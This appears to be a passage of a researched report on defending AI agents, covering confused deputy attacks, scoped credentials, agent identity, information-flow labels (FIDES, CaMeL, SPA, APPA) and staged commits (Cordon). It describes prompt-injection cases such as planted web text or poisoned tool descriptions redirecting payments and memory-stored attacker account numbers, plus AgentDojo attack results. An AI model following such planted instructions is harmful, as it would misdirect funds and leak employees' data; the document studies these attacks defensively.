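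One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using.

Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Tymshare changed the system so that a program could choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing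 records would have no capability for them to give.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also related confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence protected actions.

When handling the relocation claims, the supervisor could become the confused deputy. If text from a web page leads the payments agent to name a different payee, and the supervisor checks only that this agent may use the bank, it will attach the employer's credential to a payment directed by a stranger. The employer could follow Hardy's approach by giving the agent a reference to the employee on the current claim and no way to enter an account number. A misleading price could still raise the payment, but only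 up to the ceiling.

A correct policy can also lose its limits when a system converts it into a credential. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system issues a credential that simply permits sending email, the mail service will correctly accept a message to anybody. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as

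α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is every effect those controls allow, α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls may block some permitted actions, but must never allow one outside the policy. Software can check this only if the policy and each tool's description use a suitably limited formal language, the translation misses no effects, and the agent cannot bypass the checks.

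### Permission manifests for tools

Administrators also need to know what access each tool requires. Many tools come from MCP servers, which often run with all the privileges of the user's account. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to these servers. Each server has a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then chooses which folders and web addresses the server can access. AgentBound runs the server's unmodified code in a container with only that access.

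Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could write the manifests. They collected 296 of the most popular MCP servers. For each one, a model drafted five manifests from the code and documentation, and another model merged them. According to the merged manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed to read environment variables, and 74.1% needed to read files. Environment variables are settings that often include keys.

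The researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results, but 74% did not reply. Of those who did, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's 80.9% accuracy figure therefore comes from 17 acceptances among 21 final answers. Developers who replied may also differ from those who did not.

Two of the researchers then wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the automatic versions matched theirs on 787 of 816 permissions, or 96.4%. This figure overstates the method's reliability because it includes easy decisions, such as denying a weather tool access to the camera. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. However, 23 of the 29 errors were missing permissions, which would stop part of a tool from working but would not give it excess access.

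Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound's protection on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped all the attacks in eight of them and some in a ninth. AgentBound blocked servers from reaching files, commands or addresses outside their permissions, but it failed when a poisoned tool description changed the recipient of a cryptocurrency transfer, because the payment still went through a permitted service. The researchers had checked the manifests and approved the permissions themselves, so the test shows how well AgentBound enforces a sensible policy, not whether ordinary users would choose one.

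Containers added only a few hundred milliseconds when a server started, and less than a millisecond on average to each later operation. But AgentBound's network rules check only the destination, so they would not have caught the Cowork flaw, which depended on the account. AgentBound also installs each server's software before it restricts the network, so the installation is less protected.

### Short-lived credentials and revocation

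If a credential leaks, the damage depends on how long the credential stays valid and what it allows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that many companies give agents permanent keys because this is the quickest way to get the agents working. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) warns that a service will accept such a key from anyone who presents it. Companies also often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

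NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, work with only one service and permit only the necessary operations. Existing standards support much of this. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used way to give software limited access to an account. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the sender to prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a thief cannot use a stolen token without that key. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detailed permissions, so a token for the payments agent could specify one payee and a maximum sum. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

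An agent can keep its access long after a short-lived token expires, because many systems also issue a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Thakker told Help Net Security that an agent with a refresh token in its environment effectively holds a long-lived secret. He recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it. Even a properly limited token gives little protection against fast misuse, since an agent can copy a folder in far less than five minutes.

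The token also expires too late if a manager cancels a claim halfway through, so the employer needs a way to revoke it. In Cowork, revoking a session's token leaves the user's credentials intact, so stopping the agent does not lock the user out.

Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revocation can stop the records agent from opening another file, but it does not remove what the agent has already read. If the payments agent has already sent a request, the bank may still carry it out, and only the bank can cancel it. The employer also cannot recall personal data that has reached an outside recipient.

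### Whose identity should an agent use?

The simplest arrangement is for an agent to log in as its user. The agent can then reach everything the user can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. NIST considers this unacceptable, particularly for payments and health records, where an organisation may later need to prove who authorised an action. But an agent with only its own identity can do something for a user that the user has no right to do, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

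Thakker recommends in Help Net Security that every agent have its own identity, and that a request made for a particular person also carry that person's identity. The agent may then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. For example, if the payments agent may prepare transfers for any office but a manager may handle claims only for London, the agent could prepare transfers only for London when working for that manager. An agent that sorts support tickets for a whole business works for no particular person, so it would use only its own identity.

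The supervisor has to preserve these identities. If it uses one shared credential for all its agents, they will look identical in the bank's logs. If it forwards the manager's token through each service, someone could steal the token from any of them. Thakker speaks from professional experience and gives no test results, but Anthropic also expects the solution to combine the agent's identity with its user's.

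An agent's identity is harder to establish outside a company. An online shop does not control its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password with the agent. NIST reports that standards bodies are working on agent credentials linked to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure option is also easy to use.

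NIST has begun to develop common guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In February, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favoured adapting current standards than creating new ones.

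*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles for the project, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have a distinct identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. To prevent confused deputy attacks, NIST combines several controls, including least privilege and access decisions that do not depend on a model's judgement.

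NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI. NCCoE plans to build demonstrations with commercial products and publish a practice guide with example designs, but companies do not yet have that guide.

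## How can the environment control where data goes after an agent has read it?

Credential and network controls cannot stop every leak. The records agent is allowed both to read the file and to send messages, so it could still pass a salary to the research agent.

Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to open a document need not include permission to send it. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records needs permission to open the records, pass them to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewing agent and deliver the finished report. A supervisor that checks each request separately can confirm that the assistant may use the delivery service, but cannot determine which records the report draws on.

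The environment can use information-flow control to track data after an agent has read it. When a tool reads data, the environment labels the data. Anything the agent makes from the data inherits the label, and the supervisor compares the label with the destination before the data leaves. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the mathematics of this method.

### How labels combine

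A label's confidentiality part lists the permitted readers, and its integrity part records the trust level of the source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an experimental agent from Microsoft that uses both parts.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result takes the lower of the two trust levels. If R is the set of permitted readers, t is the trust level and ⊔ stands for combination, the rule is

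(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Both halves of the rule are based on the worst case. A summary of two files could reveal the contents of either, so anyone who isn't allowed to read one of the files must not see the summary. Text from a stranger could have changed any part of a result that draws on it, so the whole result is only as trustworthy as that text.

Suppose an agent uses an employee's salary record and a web page about living costs to suggest a larger relocation allowance. HR and finance are allowed to read the salary record.

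| Data | Permitted readers | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Salary record | HR and finance | Trusted |
| Web page | Everyone | Untrusted |
| Suggestion based on both | HR and finance | Untrusted |

The suggestion's label gives it the same readers as the salary record and the same trust level as the web page. The agent cannot add readers or raise the trust level by rewording the suggestion.

### Two policies for tool calls

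Costa and colleagues give two basic policies that use these labels:

- **Integrity:** a consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its inputs are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** a call that sends data may go ahead only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data. If D is the set of people who can read the destination and R is the set of permitted readers, D must be a subset of R.

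If the agent sends its suggestion to a mailbox that only HR can open, the message passes the confidentiality rule because HR is among the permitted readers. A message fails the rule if it goes to the moving company or to an internal mailing list with even one member outside HR and finance.

If the agent instead tries to raise the allowance in the payroll system, the integrity rule blocks the call because the suggestion depends on a web page that anyone could have written. The agent may not act on the suggestion, although HR may read it. The employer also has to decide which rules apply to each tool. If it counted messages to HR as consequential actions, the integrity rule would block those too.

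The confidentiality rule limits who can receive data when a planted instruction steers the agent, but it does not prevent the steering. On its own, the integrity rule lets the agent send a secret to anyone, provided that no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues treat such a release as intentional, although a model can misunderstand a trustworthy request. Applying both rules gives the strongest protection but blocks the most work.

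FIDES can also label the parts of a call separately. The employer could require a trusted recipient for every message but allow untrusted text in the body. For a payment, it could require a trusted payee but be less strict about the reference text.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

With labels alone, an agent becomes almost useless after it reads its first web page. Once the page enters the conversation, every later decision might depend on it, so the integrity rule blocks all consequential calls for the rest of the task.

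FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns data whose label would add restrictions to the conversation, the runtime stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can choose a call that sends the variable to HR, and the runtime then inserts the contents. The planning model never reads those contents, so an instruction in them cannot change which call it chooses.

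Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. For these, FIDES uses a second model that has no tools, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. FIDES stores the second model's answer in a new variable, which inherits the labels of the conversation and of all the data that model read.

Costa and colleagues illustrate the process with a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add any meeting to the calendar:

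1. The runtime fetches the emails and hides their text in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the second model whether the emails contain an invitation and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the second model to put the date, time and participants in another variable.
5. It passes this variable to the calendar without reading the contents.

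The yes-or-no answer is still untrusted because it depends on the emails. But it carries at most one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so an administrator may decide to let the agent act on it. Hiding text protects the agent's choice of actions but does not make the text accurate, so an attacker could still cause the agent to add a false meeting or trick the second model into writing an empty summary.

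*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which separates the two models more strictly. Its planning model turns the user's request into a program and never receives what the tools return. A second model interprets untrusted text but cannot change the program.

A fixed program is not enough on its own. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains that a plan can follow the right steps and still send money to an account number that an attacker supplied. To prevent this, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, then checks these records against rules written for each tool. The rules can be more specific than a comparison of trust levels, but someone has to write each one correctly.

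FIDES gives its planning model more freedom by letting it open a variable and read all of it, which helps when the next step depends on the details. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, so the supervisor may refuse later calls.

### What the AgentDojo tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It has 97 user tasks and a set of attacks that hide instructions in the data the agent reads. The researchers paired each task with every attack from the same setting. They used a strong version of the attacks, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools, and averaged the results over five runs.

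With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. With its policy checks off, FIDES allowed 21, because the planning model sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scorer recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected such cases and judged them harmless or wrongly scored. In some, the scorer had counted an action that the policy had blocked.

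The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but Costa and colleagues based the labels on the attacks in the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. An employer has no list of future attacks, so it would have to label its data according to who can write to it.

The protection also blocked many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an agent that enforced the labels without hiding any data.

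| Setting | No protection | Labels without hiding | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered some of the lost work in every setting except travel. The policies already allowed many of the travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding data helped little there, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

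A better model cannot recover all the losses. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The environment cannot distinguish this from prompt injection from the data flow alone, because in both cases untrusted text determines a payment. Someone first has to decide to trust the file.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The loss can be larger in individual settings, as it is for FIDES in banking.

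Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it credits the unprotected agent for tasks it completes without supervision, although many real products ask a person to approve consequential actions. They count how many approvals each agent would need if a person had to approve every call that the policy could not clear. Even basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. But the calculation assumes that the user would approve every blocked call in a successful task, and the researchers did not test this with real users.

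### Labels that last between requests

An agent with memory can read a harmful value one day and use it another. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that stores an invoice's details on Monday, including an account number chosen by an attacker. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. If the memory kept the number but lost its label, the agent would treat the attacker's account as ordinary stored data.

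Their system, SPA, stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a short description of what it represents. The planning model receives only the description. When a plan needs the stored value, the runtime retrieves it with its original label. On Tuesday, the account number is therefore still labeled untrusted, and a payment tool that requires trusted inputs will reject it.

SPA's planning model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with steps for retrieving data, calling tools, branching and repeating, so software can follow the labels through every possible path. If any path breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan. It does not tell the model why or let it try again, because an attacker's text might influence later attempts.

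Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own version of the benchmark, which splits each task into two to five requests. They used GPT-5.4-nano and ran 949 attacks in each configuration.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
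| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The memory worked well under these restrictions. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, later plans retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with label checks, compared with 95.4% without them. The rates fall to 73.4% and 80.1% if the count includes cases where the earlier request stored nothing.

The security figures are less informative than they look. In the single-request test, the label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped only four attacks, because writing the plan before reading any untrusted data had already left the attacks little to influence. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks barely test the danger SPA is meant to address, since few of the planted instructions are designed to wait for a later request.

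AgentDojo may also have become too easy. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) chose not to use it in *APPA* because recent leading models resist its attacks without any defence. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of what label checks would add against an attack designed for a particular system.

SPA has an optional mode that also hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planning model, in case an attacker wrote one of them. The planning model makes up descriptions of the tools the task needs, and SPA looks for real ones that match. This failed in about three-quarters of runs, so for now the mode's extra protection comes mainly from most tasks not being completed.

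### When restrictions accumulate

Labels become more restrictive as an agent reads. If the agent combines a file for HR and finance with a file for HR and office managers, only HR may receive the result. If it then adds a file for finance alone, nobody may receive the result, because no group may read all three. An untrusted page also makes everything that depends on it untrusted, even if the agent reads trustworthy files afterwards.

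The environment has to be this cautious because it cannot see which inputs shaped a model's answer. An answer about moving costs may not depend on the salary that appeared earlier in the conversation, but the environment has no simple way to confirm that. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that looks for the inputs that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those inputs alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model did not see the other data the second time.

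Another approach is endorsement, in which a person makes an authorised decision to trust a piece of data and raise its integrity label. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, a person must approve each of the ten resulting actions, but if the person endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten.

Their agent, Prudentia, adds this option to FIDES. It also shows the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid plans the supervisor would reject. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available.

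Endorsement saves the user effort because one decision can cover several actions. But if the user endorses an email that lists ten tasks and overlooks a planted eleventh, the agent may carry that one out without asking. Endorsing a short extract, such as one price, would be safer than endorsing a whole document.

APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, looks for a safe way to continue after the supervisor refuses a call. They prove that reading more data can never lift a restriction on where data may go or how trustworthy it must be. If the agent simply keeps searching, it will remain stuck. APPA therefore gives the agent a list of remedies that the administrator has allowed:

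- The agent completes a missing earlier step, such as a required review.
- An authorised person or program approves this exact call.
- Trusted software changes the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent does the risky reading in a temporary copy of the conversation.

The last remedy prevents restrictions from spreading. Suppose the agent needs a price from an untrusted page. APPA starts a temporary branch that inherits the main conversation's labels. The branch reads the page, returns a number in a format the main agent fixed in advance, and ends. The page's text never enters the main conversation. The agent cannot use the branch to remove restrictions already on the main conversation, because the branch inherits them too.

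A returned number can still be false, since the attacker may have chosen it. It stays untrusted unless the administrator decides to trust a number in that form. Deleting the branch also does not undo an email or payment it has already sent, so consequential actions still need checks before they take effect.

APPA calculates what the label will be after a call and applies the policy to that label. This matters for tools that both read and send data. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient in a single call. A supervisor that checked only the data already in the conversation would detect nothing confidential and allow the email.

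Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models on 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing security benchmark, and on 20 longer office scenarios called Bench-Corp. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's protection, while attacks succeeded in 30.0–39.5% of unprotected runs on Bench-Corp. But the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test.

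With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without temporary branches and 35.0% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in either case, so the remedies helped the agent complete many more tasks without weakening its protection in this test.

The researchers also compared APPA with FIDES, which allowed attacks in 26–35% of the Bench-Corp runs. But they wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and those policies did not cover several of the scenarios' requirements, such as exact recipients and the order of approvals. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much depends on the policies, rather than that the policy check in FIDES failed.

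### Who may release data more widely?

A strict confidentiality rule would stop the relocation claims at the first search, because the query would send an outside company the destination city, which comes from a personnel file that only a few people may read. The employer must therefore allow declassification, an authorised decision to release data more widely than its label permits.

A decision to release data should cover as little as possible, such as one city name per claim from a fixed list. Someone still has to judge whether even this release is acceptable. The employer must also decide when a moving price from the web may influence a payment, a decision called endorsement.

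APPA lets the administrator give this authority to a fixed program, a person or another model. Each approval covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so permission to send a city name to one service does not let the agent send it elsewhere. Prudentia does not offer declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether private data may be released depends too much on the situation, and prefer to have a person approve each call.

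*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a system that uses a separate language model to decide where data may go. It protects personal assistants from outsiders who try to obtain private information through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. In the attacks studied, an assistant that relied on written privacy instructions often failed to recognise that it was disclosing anything, so it didn't start the required consent check. It leaked 43.8–75.6% of the sensitive items.

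In FLOWSEAL, ordinary code intercepts every call that would write or share data, whether or not the assistant detects a privacy problem. If private data might reach an unknown recipient, the code has an isolated model compare the proposed message with the protected records. The model returns only a verdict that the message is safe or must be blocked. Across the tests, FLOWSEAL leaked 0–3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best instruction-based defence.

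In the algorithm published in the FIDES paper, the ordinary code that runs the agent checks the policy before each tool call and stops the call if the check fails. The language model chooses which calls to propose and which variables to open, but it cannot skip the check. This contradicts Shim and colleagues, who claim that the model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement and that FIDES therefore has the weakness they want to remove.

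FIDES may still be vulnerable to some of these attacks for other reasons. It assumes that the user's messages are trustworthy, so it would need to label an outsider's request differently from the owner's. One of the attacks reveals information through the pattern of the assistant's actions, and FIDES does not guarantee protection against that. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, so its performance against these attacks is unknown.

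FLOWSEAL's proof of confidentiality holds only if its isolated model never wrongly approves a message. That model does not see the attacker's conversation, which makes it harder to mislead, but the attacker can still influence the message it judges. The low leak rates, as judged by another language model, suggest that the isolated model usually decides correctly, but they do not provide the certainty of a fixed rule.

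### Wrong labels and indirect signals

Even a perfect check gives the wrong answer if a label is wrong. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although the sender might have shared it with others later. Missing those readers would only block legitimate work. A label that is too permissive, such as one that marks a shared folder as trusted when outsiders can edit it, would let an attacker's text control a payment.

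In one FIDES test, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent noticed a large amount and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. FIDES allowed the change because the amount was trusted and the agent had not read the untrusted description. In a real account, anyone who sends money chooses the amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the same action.

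Companies will also have tools that nobody has labelled yet. APPA marks their results as unknown and lets the agent continue until a rule depends on the missing label. It then runs approved software to determine the label, and blocks the call if the software cannot. This lets a company introduce labels gradually, but the company must trust the software that assigns them.

An agent can reveal information through its choices, even when every file and message is labeled correctly. Suppose the records agent emails a moving company only when an employee earns more than $100,000. The email may contain nothing confidential, but its arrival reveals something about the salary. FIDES restricts the data an agent sends but does not guarantee protection against this kind of signal. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it completely would, in effect, stop an agent from taking any publicly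 visible action after reading a secret.

SPA goes further by applying a condition's label to every step that depends on it. The email would inherit the salary's restrictions, and SPA would reject the plan before it ran. SPA can do this because it can examine the whole plan in advance. FIDES and APPA choose their steps as they go, and neither guarantees protection against timing-based covert channels.

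## How can consequential actions be checked before they take effect?

Labels let the supervisor refuse an action that depends on the wrong data, but an action that passes every label check can still be a mistake. The agent can undo a mistaken edit to a draft by restoring the earlier text, but the employer may be unable to reverse a mistaken payment or email. The environment therefore has to identify the actions it could not undo and hold them back until it has checked them.

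### Which actions can be undone?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes, which the table applies to the relocation claims.

| Class | What defines it | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | The action leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading the ceiling for a claim | None needed |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a draft form | Delete the draft |
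| Open to compensation | A later action makes the result acceptable | Booking a moving company | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | No later action helps, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment | None |

Which actions count as consequential depends on what the employer wants to protect. Zhai and colleagues count fetching a web page as an action with no lasting effect. The fetch does leave the page unchanged, but the request goes to an outside server, so a search query that contains a salary discloses it permanently. An administrator has to classify an action by what it sends as well as what it changes.

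Sources also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as an action that can be compensated for, because the agent can send a correction. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, counts it as irreversible, because the runtime cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Metere's stricter test is safer for private data, because a correction can't undo the disclosure of, for example, a medical note.

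The same operation can also fall into different classes depending on how it is carried out. In Metere's scheme, a file write is reversible if the runtime holds it in a buffer first, and irreversible if the tool writes straight to a remote store that the runtime cannot restore. Labeling a tool "write" therefore doesn't establish that the environment can undo what it does.

Many systems rely on snapshots, which are saved copies of a system's state. Restoring a snapshot returns the system's files to their earlier contents, but it can't retract a sent email, which is on the recipient's server and which the recipient may already have read. Restoring could even make matters worse if it erased the employer's own record that the email was sent.

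Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model or planner cannot remove these costs once an agent has acted. The employer has to change the tools instead, for example by adding a cancellation function or postponing the irreversible step. They measure how forgiving a set of tools is with the reversibility ratio

ρ = (tools with no lasting effect + reversible tools) / all tools

If the payments agent can read a ceiling, read a price, draft a transfer and release a transfer, its ratio is 3/4. The ratio weights every tool equally, so it doesn't reflect how much money the release tool can move.

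### Compensation and its limits

Database designers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. This works when a transaction lasts a fraction of a second, but one that takes hours would keep everyone else who needs those records waiting.

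Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction Tᵢ releases its records when it finishes and has a compensating transaction Cᵢ that can cancel its effect later. For a saga of n steps, the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, where 0 ≤ j < n

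Either every step succeeds, or the system cancels the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if a customer wants five airline seats and the system fails after reserving three, it must either reserve the other two or cancel all three.

To cancel a seat, the system has to subtract one from the current number of reservations rather than restore the number it recorded at the start, because other customers may have booked since then. An agent that restores an old copy of a shared file could likewise erase a colleague's work.

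Even a correct compensation may also leave the database different from what it would have been if the original transaction had never happened. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to order new stock and add the customer to a mailing list, so someone has to decide whether to cancel the order and remove the name.

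The programmer of a conventional saga writes each compensating transaction in advance. This is harder for agents because they choose their steps as they go, so the runtime needs a compensating action for every tool before it lets an agent use that tool. Garcia-Molina and Salem also require the system to store the compensating code reliably, since a crash might otherwise destroy it.

With those actions in place, an agent can adapt when a user changes a request halfway through. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule that finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and cannot be exactly reversed. The agent keeps everything before that action, repairs what came after it, and makes a new plan. If a manager changes the destination after the agent has booked a moving company, the agent keeps its earlier research on the employee's allowance and cancels the booking.

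In 1,008 test runs with the DeepSeek-V3 model, this rule produced results about as good as starting again, while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated, and a language model judged which actions conflicted with the new request. A wrong judgement could leave an unwanted booking in place.

Compensating for an action afterward works well for bookings but badly for disclosures. When an action has no good repair, it is safer to delay it until the whole task is ready for inspection.

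### How Cordon stages a task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that delays actions in this way. Cordon treats an agent's task as one transaction, even if the task takes several turns and many tool calls. It prepares and records an action as a staged effect, without releasing it yet.

Their example is an agent that investigates a computer failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to the engineers. Each step is normal, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon handles the task as follows:

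1. It intercepts every tool call and attaches the call to the current transaction. If a tool cannot describe its effects, Cordon rejects the call or records a violation.
2. It applies file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else sees them.
3. It puts outward actions, such as the Slack message, in an outbox. Each entry includes the destination, the content and a unique identifier.
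4. It records which results influenced later changes and messages. Here, the records link the log to the summary and the summary to the message.
5. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the changes, the waiting messages and the links between them together.
6. It then commits or aborts. A commit copies the approved changes to the real workspace and releases the approved messages. An abort discards both. If a person has to approve an action, Cordon holds that action in the outbox.

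Chen and colleagues express the commit condition as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, E is its set of outward actions, and W and D are its local writes and deletions. Cₜ is the set of constraints at time t, which are the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the system's policy. Cordon may commit a transaction only if it satisfies the current constraints, every outward action is still waiting, and Cordon can still undo every local change.

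The check applies the constraints in force at the moment of commit. If a manager cancels a relocation claim after the agent has prepared the payment, the payment fails the check even though every earlier step was allowed.

Validity depends on a set of rules, including confidentiality and integrity rules like those FIDES enforces before each call. Staging also lets the supervisor examine what a command actually did to the files before those changes take effect.

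In two of the test cases, Cordon found changes in the shadow copy and discarded them. In one, a routine-looking helper command had changed a sensitive configuration file. In the other, a clean-up command had stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. A supervisor that saw only the text of each command could have approved both.

The check depends on the accuracy of Cordon's records of what influenced what. If a model rewords a secret and the runtime misses the connection, the message will look harmless. Staging also works better for tasks an agent can finish without seeing a response, such as writing a report, than for tasks that depend on one, such as choosing between two flats after the landlords have answered. For a task like choosing a flat, the environment has to release the enquiry first and treat what follows as a new transaction.

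### Three payments and a crash

Suppose the payments agent handles three relocation claims in one task. It prepares payments of $2,400 to Anna, $1,800 to Ben and $3,100 to Carla. Carla has also emailed new bank details, and the employer lets the agent prepare changes to the payroll register but not make them. A supervisor that works like Cordon writes the new details to a shadow copy of the register and puts the three payments in the outbox.

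The supervisor must compare the payment with the real register, where the account does not match, rather than with the shadow copy. The shadow copy already shows Carla's new account because the agent put it there, so the payment would match it even if a fraudster had sent the email. The supervisor can also see from the dependency records that the payment and the register change both rely on the same email.

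Everything now waits until a manager approves each transfer and HR approves the new bank details, as the employer requires. HR calls Carla on the phone number already in her file, and she confirms the change. After both approvals, the supervisor records exactly what it is about to do, updates the real register and starts sending the payments. The bank accepts Anna's payment, but the system crashes before the supervisor receives the reply.

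| Item | Before approval | After the crash | If it later proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to Anna | In the outbox | Sent, but without a recorded reply | Ask Anna or the bank to return the money |
| Payment to Ben | In the outbox | Still in the outbox | Cancel it before release |
| Payment to Carla | In the outbox, linked to the new details | Still in the outbox | Cancel it before release |
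| Carla's bank details | In the shadow copy | In the real register | Restore the old details and trace any payments made since |

Anna's payment is the dangerous one, because the supervisor's own records don't show whether she has been paid. Sending the payment again might pay her twice, while assuming it succeeded might leave her unpaid.

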